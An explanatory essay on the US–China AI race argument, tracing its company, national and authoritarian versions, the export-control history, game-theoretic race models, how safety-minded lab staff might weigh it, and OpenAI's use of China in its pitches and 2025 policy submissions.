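# The US–China AI race argument and its influence on safety researchers

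## What the race argument says and whom it addresses

The US–China AI race argument is the claim that the United States must build advanced artificial intelligence before China does, and that slowing down or regulating heavily at home would give China the lead. Company executives, essayists and officials of both American parties have made this argument since 2023, though its parts are older. The advanced AI in question is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The race framing presents AI development as a contest with China that the United States must win.

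The firms nearest to AGI are the frontier labs, which build the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead, with a few others behind. These labs most need compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Under President Biden, Washington's main tool against Chinese AI became export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China.

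Most writing about the race argument treats it as addressed to the government. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) names the US national security and regulatory apparatus as the intended audience and adds that China's leaders hear it too. The argument also has an audience inside the AI labs. Some people there took the work because the systems they build frighten them, and the race argument gives them a reason to keep building.

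### The staff who joined out of worry

Safety-motivated staff are employees who took or kept a frontier lab job largely to reduce the dangers of AI. Some work on safety teams, while others train models or maintain research infrastructure. Their fears are serious. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that in September 2026 Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in the same exchange that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". That is one insider's impression, and it may not hold at other labs.

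*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to people worried about catastrophic risks, sets out the usual case for joining a company whose product one fears. Insiders have stronger models to study, more compute and better-informed colleagues than outsiders do. They can protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. A responsible lab at the frontier may also influence its competitors. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for example, seem to have followed Anthropic's 2023 "responsible scaling policy" with similar frameworks. But 80,000 Hours also warned that "the overwhelming majority of roles" at these companies probably speed up progress towards the systems that worry its readers.

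The labs cannot easily do without these people. 80,000 Hours thinks applicants are making a weak argument when they reason, as they sometimes do, that someone else would do the work anyway. The person who gets the offer is probably better than the runner-up, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that the labs are short of talent. Staff also see new systems before anyone else. OpenAI told reporters in September 2026 that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than anything it had released. Until such a model comes out, outsiders depend largely on the company and its employees to learn how it behaves.

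Lab staff can also leave or speak out. Jacob Coxon did both that September, quitting Anthropic and saying in a long public post that neither it nor OpenAI, a former employer, was acting responsibly. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that two months earlier, lab employees, including senior executives, had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. *What should you do next?*, by 80,000 Hours, tells lab staff that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon" and mentions OpenAI employees whose complaints about the company's political activities led it to make commitments.

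Researchers' influence over their labs may well be temporary, because a lab that needs fewer researchers has less to fear from their objections. The signatories of the July open letter wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research (reprinted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

### Three different rivals

The race argument is "if we don't, they will." A 2023 essay in Time described some people's worry that unless "we" sprint forward, someone less responsible will, where "we" can mean researchers in the West or only those in a particular lab or company. "They" can mean any of three quite different rivals, and speakers switch between them so often that each version of the argument needs a name.

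In the company version, the rival is another lab, usually an American one. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as people who understand the risks and are still "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no competitor would behave as responsibly. Marks cited both commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors as reasons that companies keep building. Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and left about three months before writing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), traces the reasoning to the premise that the world is better off if the people developing AGI understand its dangers and will make sacrifices to avoid them. Zarkesh still considers that premise sincere, and writes that for anyone who believes this of Anthropic, there is "a strong altruistic case for keeping Anthropic ahead". But Zarkesh came to be disturbed by how much it took to justify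 any decision that might let the company fall behind. This reasoning does not depend on China. 80,000 Hours also accepts a form of it, on the condition that an unusually responsible company really exists.

In the China version of the argument, the rival is a country. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats: "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". Which American lab arrives first and whether Chinese labs are careless are secondary, because the fear is that America will lose its military and economic position to China, which could happen even if China is careful.

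In the authoritarian version, the rival is a kind of government. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, as saying that either "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in the summer of 2026 about authoritarian governments building models more powerful than American ones (Willison, 2026). The fear is that such a government would have AI that works exactly as its owners intend and would use it to watch and control people. By the same reasoning, an American government that turned authoritarian would also be a bad winner, though few who use this version say much about that.

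The three versions call for different remedies. A law binding every American lab would largely answer the company version, since a careful lab could then slow down without losing ground to a careless American rival. The same law would not answer the China version and might strengthen it. That version calls for either an agreement with Beijing that each side could verify, or an American lead large enough that labs could give up some of it to be more careful. Someone persuaded by the authoritarian version might reject even a well-enforced agreement if it left the Chinese Communist Party with powerful AI.

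The versions of the argument also depend on different evidence. The company version depends on whether one lab is safer than another, and the China version on what Chinese labs can do and what the Chinese government wants. The authoritarian version depends on a political judgement that many people would make without knowing anything about chips.

People often conflate the race between companies with the race between countries. The Time essay's example of a more reckless lab is one in China, so a company and a country become a single threat. The July 2026 statement describes competitive pressure on "each company—and country". Werner noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used a kind of royal "we" in a 2024 newspaper article to mean both himself and the United States. The confusion has practical consequences for lab staff. An Anthropic engineer might work late to release a model before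 OpenAI does and give China as the reason, but OpenAI is American too. Beating it by a month adds little to the American lead, except indirectly, by pushing both labs to go faster.

### Why coming first might matter

Losing some market share, the usual result of coming second in most industries, would not justify taking serious risks to come first. Supporters of the race argument therefore appeal to the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a technological edge large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. According to Transformer, this idea became popular in US policy circles after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, along with the beliefs that AGI is near (short timelines) and that it will arrive suddenly (fast takeoff).

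Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, is supposed to turn a small lead into a lasting one. If one lab is six months ahead when its models become good enough to take over the research, those models design better successors, which work faster still. By the time the rival reaches the same threshold, the leader may be several generations ahead.

Arbel and Tokson, two law professors who reject the race framing, accept that this could produce a durable lead but doubt that it will. They argue that the gap would last only if growth were exponential, and technologies usually run into diminishing returns. Hardware, industrial capacity and electricity also limit everyone. In their view, the follower would catch up soon after its own systems entered the cycle. They still think an American lead is worth having, but deny that it justifies exempting AI from the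 cost-benefit analysis applied to every other technology.

### From Beijing's plan to the chip controls

The Chinese government has also used the language of competition. On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and calls for China to build a "first-mover advantage". China was to be level with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies and applications by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

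The plan also acknowledges weaknesses, including China's lack of core algorithms and high-end chips. Its goals for 2030 concern research standing, industry, public services and defence, but not AGI.

Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to that year. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS paid for an article in The Atlantic that placed the United States "at the precipice of another defining moment in history", and Altman was already telling US intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project".

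Mark Zuckerberg made the race argument to the Senate on 10 April 2018. The hearing was about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of some 87 million Facebook users, and Senator Orrin Hatch asked which new laws would help and which would not. According to CNN's *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg Testifies Before Congress* (2018), Zuckerberg answered that sensitive features such as facial recognition should require special consent, but that American companies must remain able to innovate in them, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Press photographs of his notes showed that he had prepared a blunter line, "break up strengthens Chinese companies", which Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points* quotes.

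That exchange already contained the full argument that restraint at home helps China, although nobody in it was talking about AGI. The argument also suited a company facing regulation, but that does not make it false. Quartz pointed out that China then had three billion-dollar companies devoted to facial recognition while the United States had none. It attributed much of the difference to the Chinese government, which backed the technology and openly used it for public surveillance.

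The argument gained official standing in 2021 with the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan body of 15 members chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Schmidt and his vice chair, Work, wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". They judged China a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications. In the next paragraph they called the contest "a values competition" and pointed to Chinese surveillance and repression, so the letter combines the version of the argument about China with the version about authoritarianism.

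Schmidt and Work wanted $40 billion for AI research and perhaps $35 billion for domestic chipmaking, and expected the eventual cost to reach hundreds of billions. They also allowed for racing "together with partners" towards goals such as vaccines. According to Transformer, the full report also recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

On 16 September, Sullivan (2022) said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that the United States had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of competitors in key technologies. He said this was no longer enough for advanced chips, and that the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

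Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department issued two rules, summarised in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). Exporters now needed licences to send China advanced computing chips, items for its supercomputers, and tools for factories making chips beyond set thresholds. For the most advanced kinds of logic chip, the threshold was 16 or 14 nanometres and below. Officials would deny licences for such factories by default if a Chinese company owned them. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) noted that, at a public briefing on 13 October, officials tied the rules to Sullivan's remark about the size of the lead.

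The government's stated reasons for the controls were weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. One official cited China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, set out in its 2017 plan, but neither Sullivan's speech nor the Commerce announcement mentions AGI. Transformer argues that worry about AGI was also part of the motive, citing WIRED reporting that traces the controls to a handful of officials, including Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. The reporting is suggestive about what these officials believed, but weaker evidence of why the government adopted the policy. It does show that the same person could worry about both AI catastrophe and China before ChatGPT existed.

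### Two possible effects on staff

The company version already has a history in the industry, since researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace had left to found Anthropic by 2021. A safety-motivated employee in 2026 can hear all three versions from executives, officials and colleagues. One question is whether this makes such employees more willing to accelerate AI development, for example by working to make models more capable, or by dropping an objection to a release because a worse rival would otherwise get there first. The other is whether it makes them slower to speak out, since public criticism of a comparatively careful lab might help a careless one, and a call for American restraint might help China. In a resignation post, Coxon asked other lab researchers something close to both questions: whether they should keep their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or use the moment "to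 call for different conditions".

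## The logic of "if we don't, they will"

Whether the race argument ought to move lab staff depends partly on whether it is sound, which is hard to judge from the one-sentence form in which people usually meet it. Written out in full, the China version needs five premises:

1. China will build AGI whatever the United States does.
2. It matters greatly who gets there first.
3. A Chinese win would be worse than an American one.
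4. An American slowdown would change who gets there first.
5. Going faster does not add more danger than it removes.

Someone who accepts all five premises should want the United States to race. If they reject even one, they should not want this, at least not for this reason, and what they should want instead depends on which premise they reject.

The argument assumes that China will build AGI whatever the United States does. If that is false, an American slowdown gives China no advantage, and the main drawback of waiting is that the benefits of AGI come later. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China is now racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They also warn that Beijing may feel compelled to start if it comes to believe there is a race. China would then be responding to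 America, so the assumption could still be false even if China ended up racing.

If it matters little who builds AGI first, the United States may still want AGI, but it has no reason to run large risks to get it a few months sooner. Rendall and colleagues report disagreement about how much being first matters. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and others think espionage would soon erase any lead.

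The argument assumes that a Chinese win would be worse than an American one, which most Americans will find hard to doubt. Without that assumption, only the winner's carefulness would matter, not its nationality. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) prefer a world led by a democratic America to one led by China or Russia, but question whether America would lead as a democracy if it won. Whoever controlled a technology that could overpower foreign armies would have the same advantage over everyone else in the United States, so the right comparison is between China and whatever America became after winning.

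The fourth premise can fail even if China is racing and a Chinese win would be terrible. America might be far enough ahead to slow down and still come first. Or Chinese labs might keep pace by stealing American research, in which case an American slowdown would slow both countries. Someone who believes either of these can fear a Chinese win and still think a slowdown wouldn't make one much more likely. Amodei relied on the fourth premise when he argued in 2026 that the American lead limits how far America can slow down.

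Rejecting the last premise weakens the argument most, because racing would then be the wrong response even to a real Chinese threat. Katzke and Futerman argue that accepting the second premise makes the fifth hard to defend. Superintelligence would have to improve very fast to give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, or rivals would catch up. But the faster it improves, the less time there is to work out how to control it. And a nuclear-armed rival that expected to end up at America's mercy would have a reason to attack American data centres before that happened.

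The best reply is that moving fast now can allow caution later. Rendall and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that with a healthy lead, the United States could "cash in" part of it to get safety right. The plan is coherent, but it works only if the leader actually stops to use its lead that way. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would.

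### A worked example

The example below uses invented numbers to show how the premises interact. Suppose losing control of AGI does 1 unit of harm, and a Chinese win does *h* units more harm than an American win. If *h* is 0.5, a Chinese win is half as bad as losing control. The table gives the expected harm from racing and from two versions of a unilateral slowdown.

| American policy | Chance of losing control | Chance China is first, if control holds | Expected cost |
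|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 20% | 10% | 0.20 + 0.08*h* |
| Slow down, small effect on the order | 15% | 15% | 0.15 + 0.1275*h* |
| Slow down, large effect on the order | 15% | 30% | 0.15 + 0.255*h* |

In the second row, slowing down is better than racing as long as *h* is below about 1.05. Racing makes sense only for someone who thinks a Chinese win would be at least slightly worse than losing control of AGI. In the third row, the threshold drops to about 0.29, so someone who thinks a Chinese win would be a third as bad as losing control should race. Two people who agree about China and the danger of AI could still disagree about policy because they disagree about how much a slowdown changes who wins.

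The same arithmetic can be applied to cases where a premise is false. If slowing down leaves China's chance at 10 per cent, the threshold for *h* rises to 10, and almost nobody should race. A coordinated slowdown would work in roughly this way, lowering the danger without changing who is ahead. If instead racing adds no danger, so that the chance of losing control is 15 per cent either way, racing is the better choice for any *h* above zero.

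People have held very different values of *h*. Rendall and colleagues cite a passage that recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implies an *h* above 1. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, whose *h* was close to zero. Discussing the fear that the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, he said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the chance of ending mankind.

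Katzke and Futerman oppose racing, but they also describe a scenario in which a state would choose to race. In this scenario, the United States is close to building superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it goes ahead. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build the system instead. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. Katzke and Futerman's case for cooperation depends on lowering the 20 per cent figure, which an agreement might do but American restraint alone might not.

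The table leaves out war, and it treats a Chinese lab as no more likely to lose control of its AI than an American one. Someone who thinks Chinese labs are more careless would need to add that extra danger to *h*.

### Why rivals cut corners

The table also treats China's behaviour as fixed, but in a race each side reacts to the other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from. In this model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

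A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e*, or "enmity", is the same as *h* above, the harm of a rival's win as a share of the harm of a disaster.

They then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The reduction also adds ε of risk in the 1/*n* of cases the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure exceeds 1, the equilibrium is full safety.

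With two teams, μ at 1 and enmity at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it rises to 80 per cent. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the chance to zero. This is awkward for people who use the race framing to promote safety, because persuading both sides that the other's victory would be intolerable raises enmity and leads each to take risks it would not otherwise have wanted.

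The effect of extra teams also matters for the company version of the argument. When worried researchers leave a careless lab to found a careful one, they add a competitor, which in this case makes disaster more likely. But every team in the model has the same values, so the model cannot represent a lab that would hold back when others would not. Supporters and critics of the company version disagree about whether such a lab exists.

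In this model, surprisingly, more information can make the race more dangerous. Suppose two teams have full enmity and μ is 2, so that capability matters more than corner-cutting. The risk of disaster is zero when the teams know neither side's capability. It rises to 33 per cent when each team knows only its own, because weak teams gamble to compensate, and to about 42 per cent when each knows both. The leader then sees exactly how close its rival is and keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. Even accurate news that China is close behind can therefore increase the danger in this model.

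That result depends on the strong assumption that the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race. Information about rivals then has opposite effects: some states learn that they are close and cut safety, while others learn that they are far apart and relax. The race is safer when this information is public than when it is private, unless small differences in performance almost decide the winner. So there is no general case for keeping people ignorant of the lead. If AI research involves a lot of luck, an accurate account of how far behind China is would probably reduce the pressure to cut safety.

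### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust game

Supporters of racing often describe the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to. The difference matters for policy because a promise to stop is worthless in a prisoner's dilemma unless cheating is punished, while in a trust dilemma each side mainly needs to be confident that the other has stopped.

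In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. Katzke and Futerman therefore think an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect. This conclusion depends on the gap between 10 and 2, which comes from their view that racing risks war, loss of control and the end of American democracy.

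*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the think tank RAND, shows what determines which of the two games the countries are playing. In its model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated programme. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*.

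A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than *c*, and a trust game if it is smaller. For example, if coming first is worth 8 more than coming second and the slower country still has a one-in-four chance of coming first, the gain is 2. Both countries then race if *c* is 1, but both can safely hold back if *c* is 3. Despite its title, the report does not identify which game matches the real world.

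In both games, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too. This result, which seems to prove "if we don't, they will", depends on the assumption that two reckless programmes are no more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations and note that strategies would change if it were false. It seems likely to be false, since either programme could go wrong and each pushes the other to hurry.

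They also model a game with many rounds, in which ordinary AI products earn money until AGI arrives. Restraint is then easier to sustain if careful development is profitable and AGI is unlikely in any given round. As AGI looks closer, those interim profits matter less and the choice depends mainly on the one-off comparison between gain and cost. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, finds that risks that accumulate over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

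*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the game becomes a trust game when the probability of doom, meaning takeover by a misaligned superintelligence, is high enough. If doom is *k* times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + *k*), which is 10 per cent when *k* is 9 and 1 per cent when *k* is 99. According to the post, two heads of frontier labs, Amodei and Elon Musk, have given explicit probabilities of 10 per cent or more.

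Much of the race argument is about losing, but that formula leaves out how bad losing would be because it covers only whether a state would race against a rival that had really stopped. Fear of losing matters when the state is unsure whether its rival will stop. With a 20 per cent risk of doom, and doom nine times as bad as winning is good, the post's payoffs imply that a state should pause if it is at least 44 per cent confident that its rival will. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, the state needs to be at least 71 per cent confident. So a hawk and a dove could agree that this is a trust game but disagree about how much inspection a treaty needs.

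The models so far treat the two countries as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets one be ahead. In its model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, pausing carries none, and a country that pauses can still come first. When the rivals are level and the winner takes everything, the formulas predict a race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, a trust game if it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times that value, and a pause by both sides if it is higher.

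In the model, a country with a large lead wins 88 per cent of the time if both countries move at equal speed, and about 62 per cent of the time if it pauses while its rival races. It should still pause once the harm assigned to catastrophe exceeds about 1.35, while the country behind should keep racing until that value reaches about 3.6. Between these two values, in a region Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", the rival will race and the leader is still better off not racing.

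This seriously weakens the idea that a rival's racing settles whether to race, but it does not show that the United States is in that position. The result holds only if the leader has a large lead and a pause removes all the danger on its side, which real pauses are unlikely to do. In the model, each country also chooses only once, whereas a real leader could pause and then start again if its rival got too close.

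### From a country to one researcher

All these models treat a country or a team as a single player. Roussel and colleagues concede that real policy comes out of "nested games" among people inside each country, and mention a governing party that thinks about the next election. A lab researcher has even less control over that policy, so someone at Anthropic deciding whether to spend next year making models more capable is not choosing between the rows of the table above.

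An average researcher may have little effect on a lab's speed. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab has 1,000 researchers and its speed is proportional to their number. One researcher then accounts for a thousandth of the year's progress, or about nine hours. If the lab would otherwise have hired someone 90 per cent as good, the difference is less than an hour, and it is smaller still if the lab is short of chips rather than people. These averages mean little for the rare researcher whose idea saves months.

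But a researcher's small influence doesn't by itself defeat the argument. If one person's work shifts both the danger and the odds of an American win by a millionth of what national policy would, the balance between the two stays the same, so whatever justified racing for the country would also justify it for the researcher. And a millionth of a catastrophe that could kill everyone is still large compared with the effects of most careers.

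The argument fails because an American lab's closest rivals are mostly American too. When one lab gains time, it adds little to the US lead over China, but it makes its rivals hurry, which is dangerous in itself. A researcher could therefore accept the China version of the argument completely, work hard to make an American lab faster, and add much more to the risk than to the lead.

Replaceability complicates the argument further, because the effect of taking a job is the difference between what happens if this person takes it and what happens if the runner-up does. If 80,000 Hours is right that the runner-up is usually worse, a talented researcher who joins a capabilities team does speed it up. People also tend to apply replaceability to the harm of joining but not to the good. If someone else would have done the same work, joining does little of either. Safety-motivated researchers can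 reasonably claim that they differ from the runner-up in caution rather than skill, because they would object to a bad release and the runner-up would not, but then the value of taking the job depends on whether they actually object.

The replaceability argument also applies only to individuals acting alone. A lab can replace one researcher who refuses to work on a dangerous project, but it would struggle to replace two hundred. The two hundred are in a trust game of their own, because if each of them decides that refusing is pointless, the project goes ahead even though they would all have preferred it to stop.

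A researcher also has more options than a country does in these models. They can work on alignment, protect model weights or test systems for a government. Even someone who thinks America must race should often prefer these options. In the racing row of the table, cutting the chance of losing control by one percentage point is worth more than cutting China's chance of coming first by one point, unless *h* is above about 1.1. Safety research can also help whichever side wins. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want a Soviet accident either.

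The personal stakes differ as well. A reader of the LessWrong post observed that for an individual decision-maker, fast progress could be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. The post's author thought government officials were not weighing this but heads of labs might be. Researchers also have salaries and shares to consider. These interests give people a reason to check the race argument more carefully when it supports what they already wanted to do, though they don't make the argument false.

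Some would add that a person may refuse to help build something dangerous even when someone else is sure to build it. On that view, "they will" is not a good enough reason for an individual, though it may be for a government with a duty to protect its citizens. Someone who judges actions only by their results will disagree, but their argument depends on being right about what rivals will do. Albert Einstein, who warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that Germany might build an atomic bomb, later regretted acting on that belief. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote him as saying that, had he known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

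## How AI companies have used the argument

AI labs have made the race argument to people they wanted to hire, to investors and to governments. The rival has changed over time. OpenAI's founders first presented Google as the rival.

### Google as the first rival

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since it would happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and said they would "aggressively support all regulation". The exchange, published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, contains almost exactly the companies' version of the race argument but does not mention China.

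The founders' objection to Google was partly about power. Musk wrote in February 2016 that Google's lab DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy" and that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two other founders, shared Musk's fear that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship". In September 2017, during negotiations over a new structure for OpenAI, they told Musk that the control he wanted could let him become a dictator too. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over. OpenAI's founders were already using a form of the authoritarian version of the argument, and two of them applied it to their own side. The labs' later papers for Washington seldom do this.

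The cause also helped with hiring. Brockman wrote in November 2015 that the launch announcement mostly needed to appeal to researchers, especially those OpenAI hoped to hire. He wanted to talk about "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company", which he thought was also the best way to become a leading research institution. When DeepMind prepared large counteroffers that December, Altman asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. An hour later, Altman reported that the team felt great and were saying DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

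In January 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". To keep it, he wanted OpenAI to put more effort into safety and to make clear that it would not "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". He called this a "better red than dead" outlook, which means an *h* below 1 in the worked example above. Brockman was writing privately to people he had no need to recruit, so he probably meant it. But the founders also knew that their ideals helped them hire. In 2016 Sutskever had written that sharing everything was right for the time being "for recruitment purposes", although OpenAI could stop sharing its science later.

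OpenAI put Brockman's position into its Charter in April 2018. The Charter said OpenAI would stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first, which would typically mean a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In March 2019, Altman's draft announcement of OpenAI's new for-profit arm repeated that OpenAI would merge with such an organisation to avoid a race, even if investors got nothing. The promise is hard to test because OpenAI decides which projects qualify. OpenAI would also be unlikely to call a Chinese rival value-aligned, so the promise does little to prevent a race with one.

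OpenAI's founders had wanted to keep AGI away from Google, but competing with Google cost more than the nonprofit could raise. In December 2018 Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to Google at 0 per cent without a dramatic change, and said it needed "billions per year immediately". Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI released emails like this to show that Musk had backed its for-profit plans, so the selection suits OpenAI. Much of the money eventually came from Microsoft, and OpenAI came to depend on another technology giant. According to Fortune (2023), Altman's team would in effect hand Microsoft control of OpenAI until Microsoft had earned back its investment and more.

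### China enters the pitch

On 21 July 2017, the day after Beijing released its AI plan, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a New York Times report about it. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and suggested that this was perhaps "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed completely. He proposed that OpenAI remain a nonprofit until the end of the year, become a for-profit in 2018, and turn into a "government project" at an unspecified later date. He and Musk had already discussed moving away from the nonprofit a week earlier, so China was an additional reason for the change. Musk was worried that China would steal OpenAI's work, rather than that a Chinese lab would pull ahead by its own efforts.

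Altman reportedly made a much bigger claim to the government. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported it in a New Yorker investigation, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, and discussed the investigation on a Lawfare podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). According to Transformer's summary, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* adds that he made the claim repeatedly and, when officials asked for his source, answered, "I've heard things." An official who looked into it concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

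The official's words don't quite establish that Altman made the claim up, as Futurism concludes, because he could have believed a rumour and still used it as a sales pitch. They are also one official's judgement, made public about nine years later. Still, Altman seems to have offered no evidence, and China's published plan contained no AGI project. Brockman's email shows that OpenAI's leaders were thinking about a government project that same summer, so they had a use for the claim whether or not Altman believed it.

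### OpenAI's requests in 2025

By 2025 OpenAI was making this argument in public. On 13 March it sent the White House its proposals for President Trump's AI Action Plan. In them, Lehane, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, wrote that America was approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" (Lehane, 2025). Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the document. Lehane made requests in five areas and cited China in support of each.

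| What OpenAI asked for | How China supported the request |
|---|---|
| Protection from state AI laws, including those on the security of frontier models | The laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones |
| Easier exports of American AI to most countries, with no national caps on compute, and bans on Chinese AI equipment | China will otherwise supply these countries and coerce some of them into using its AI |
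| A right to train models on copyrighted material | Chinese developers will use the material whatever the law says |
| Tax credits, loans, government purchase guarantees and faster permits for data centres and power | Investors' money will otherwise go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party |
| Faster government purchasing of AI and quicker security clearances for labs | China has ambitious targets for using AI in its government and military |

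Lehane was right that a state law binds an American lab more tightly than a Chinese one, so it could reduce the United States' lead. The size of that effect depends on what the law requires. Lehane gave only the number of AI bills that state legislators had proposed that year, 781, which is little evidence of how much any of them would slow a lab. He singled out SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. In place of such laws, he wanted a "purely voluntary" partnership with the federal government. He did not ask for a binding federal rulebook, which a company could reasonably prefer to fifty state ones.

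His copyright argument was weaker. He wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies lost the right to train on copyrighted work. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the submission, in which the American lead also depends on chips, energy and capital. The same reasoning would count against almost any rule, including a good safety rule, because companies somewhere will always ignore it.

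That summer's Action Plan called for fewer regulatory barriers, discouraged state AI laws, and promised faster data-centre construction and government purchasing. These measures overlap heavily with Lehane's list, but that doesn't show that OpenAI changed anyone's mind. Trump had already revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day in office, two months before Lehane wrote. In a follow-up submission in October, OpenAI (2025) welcomed the plan's attention to chips, data, talent and energy.

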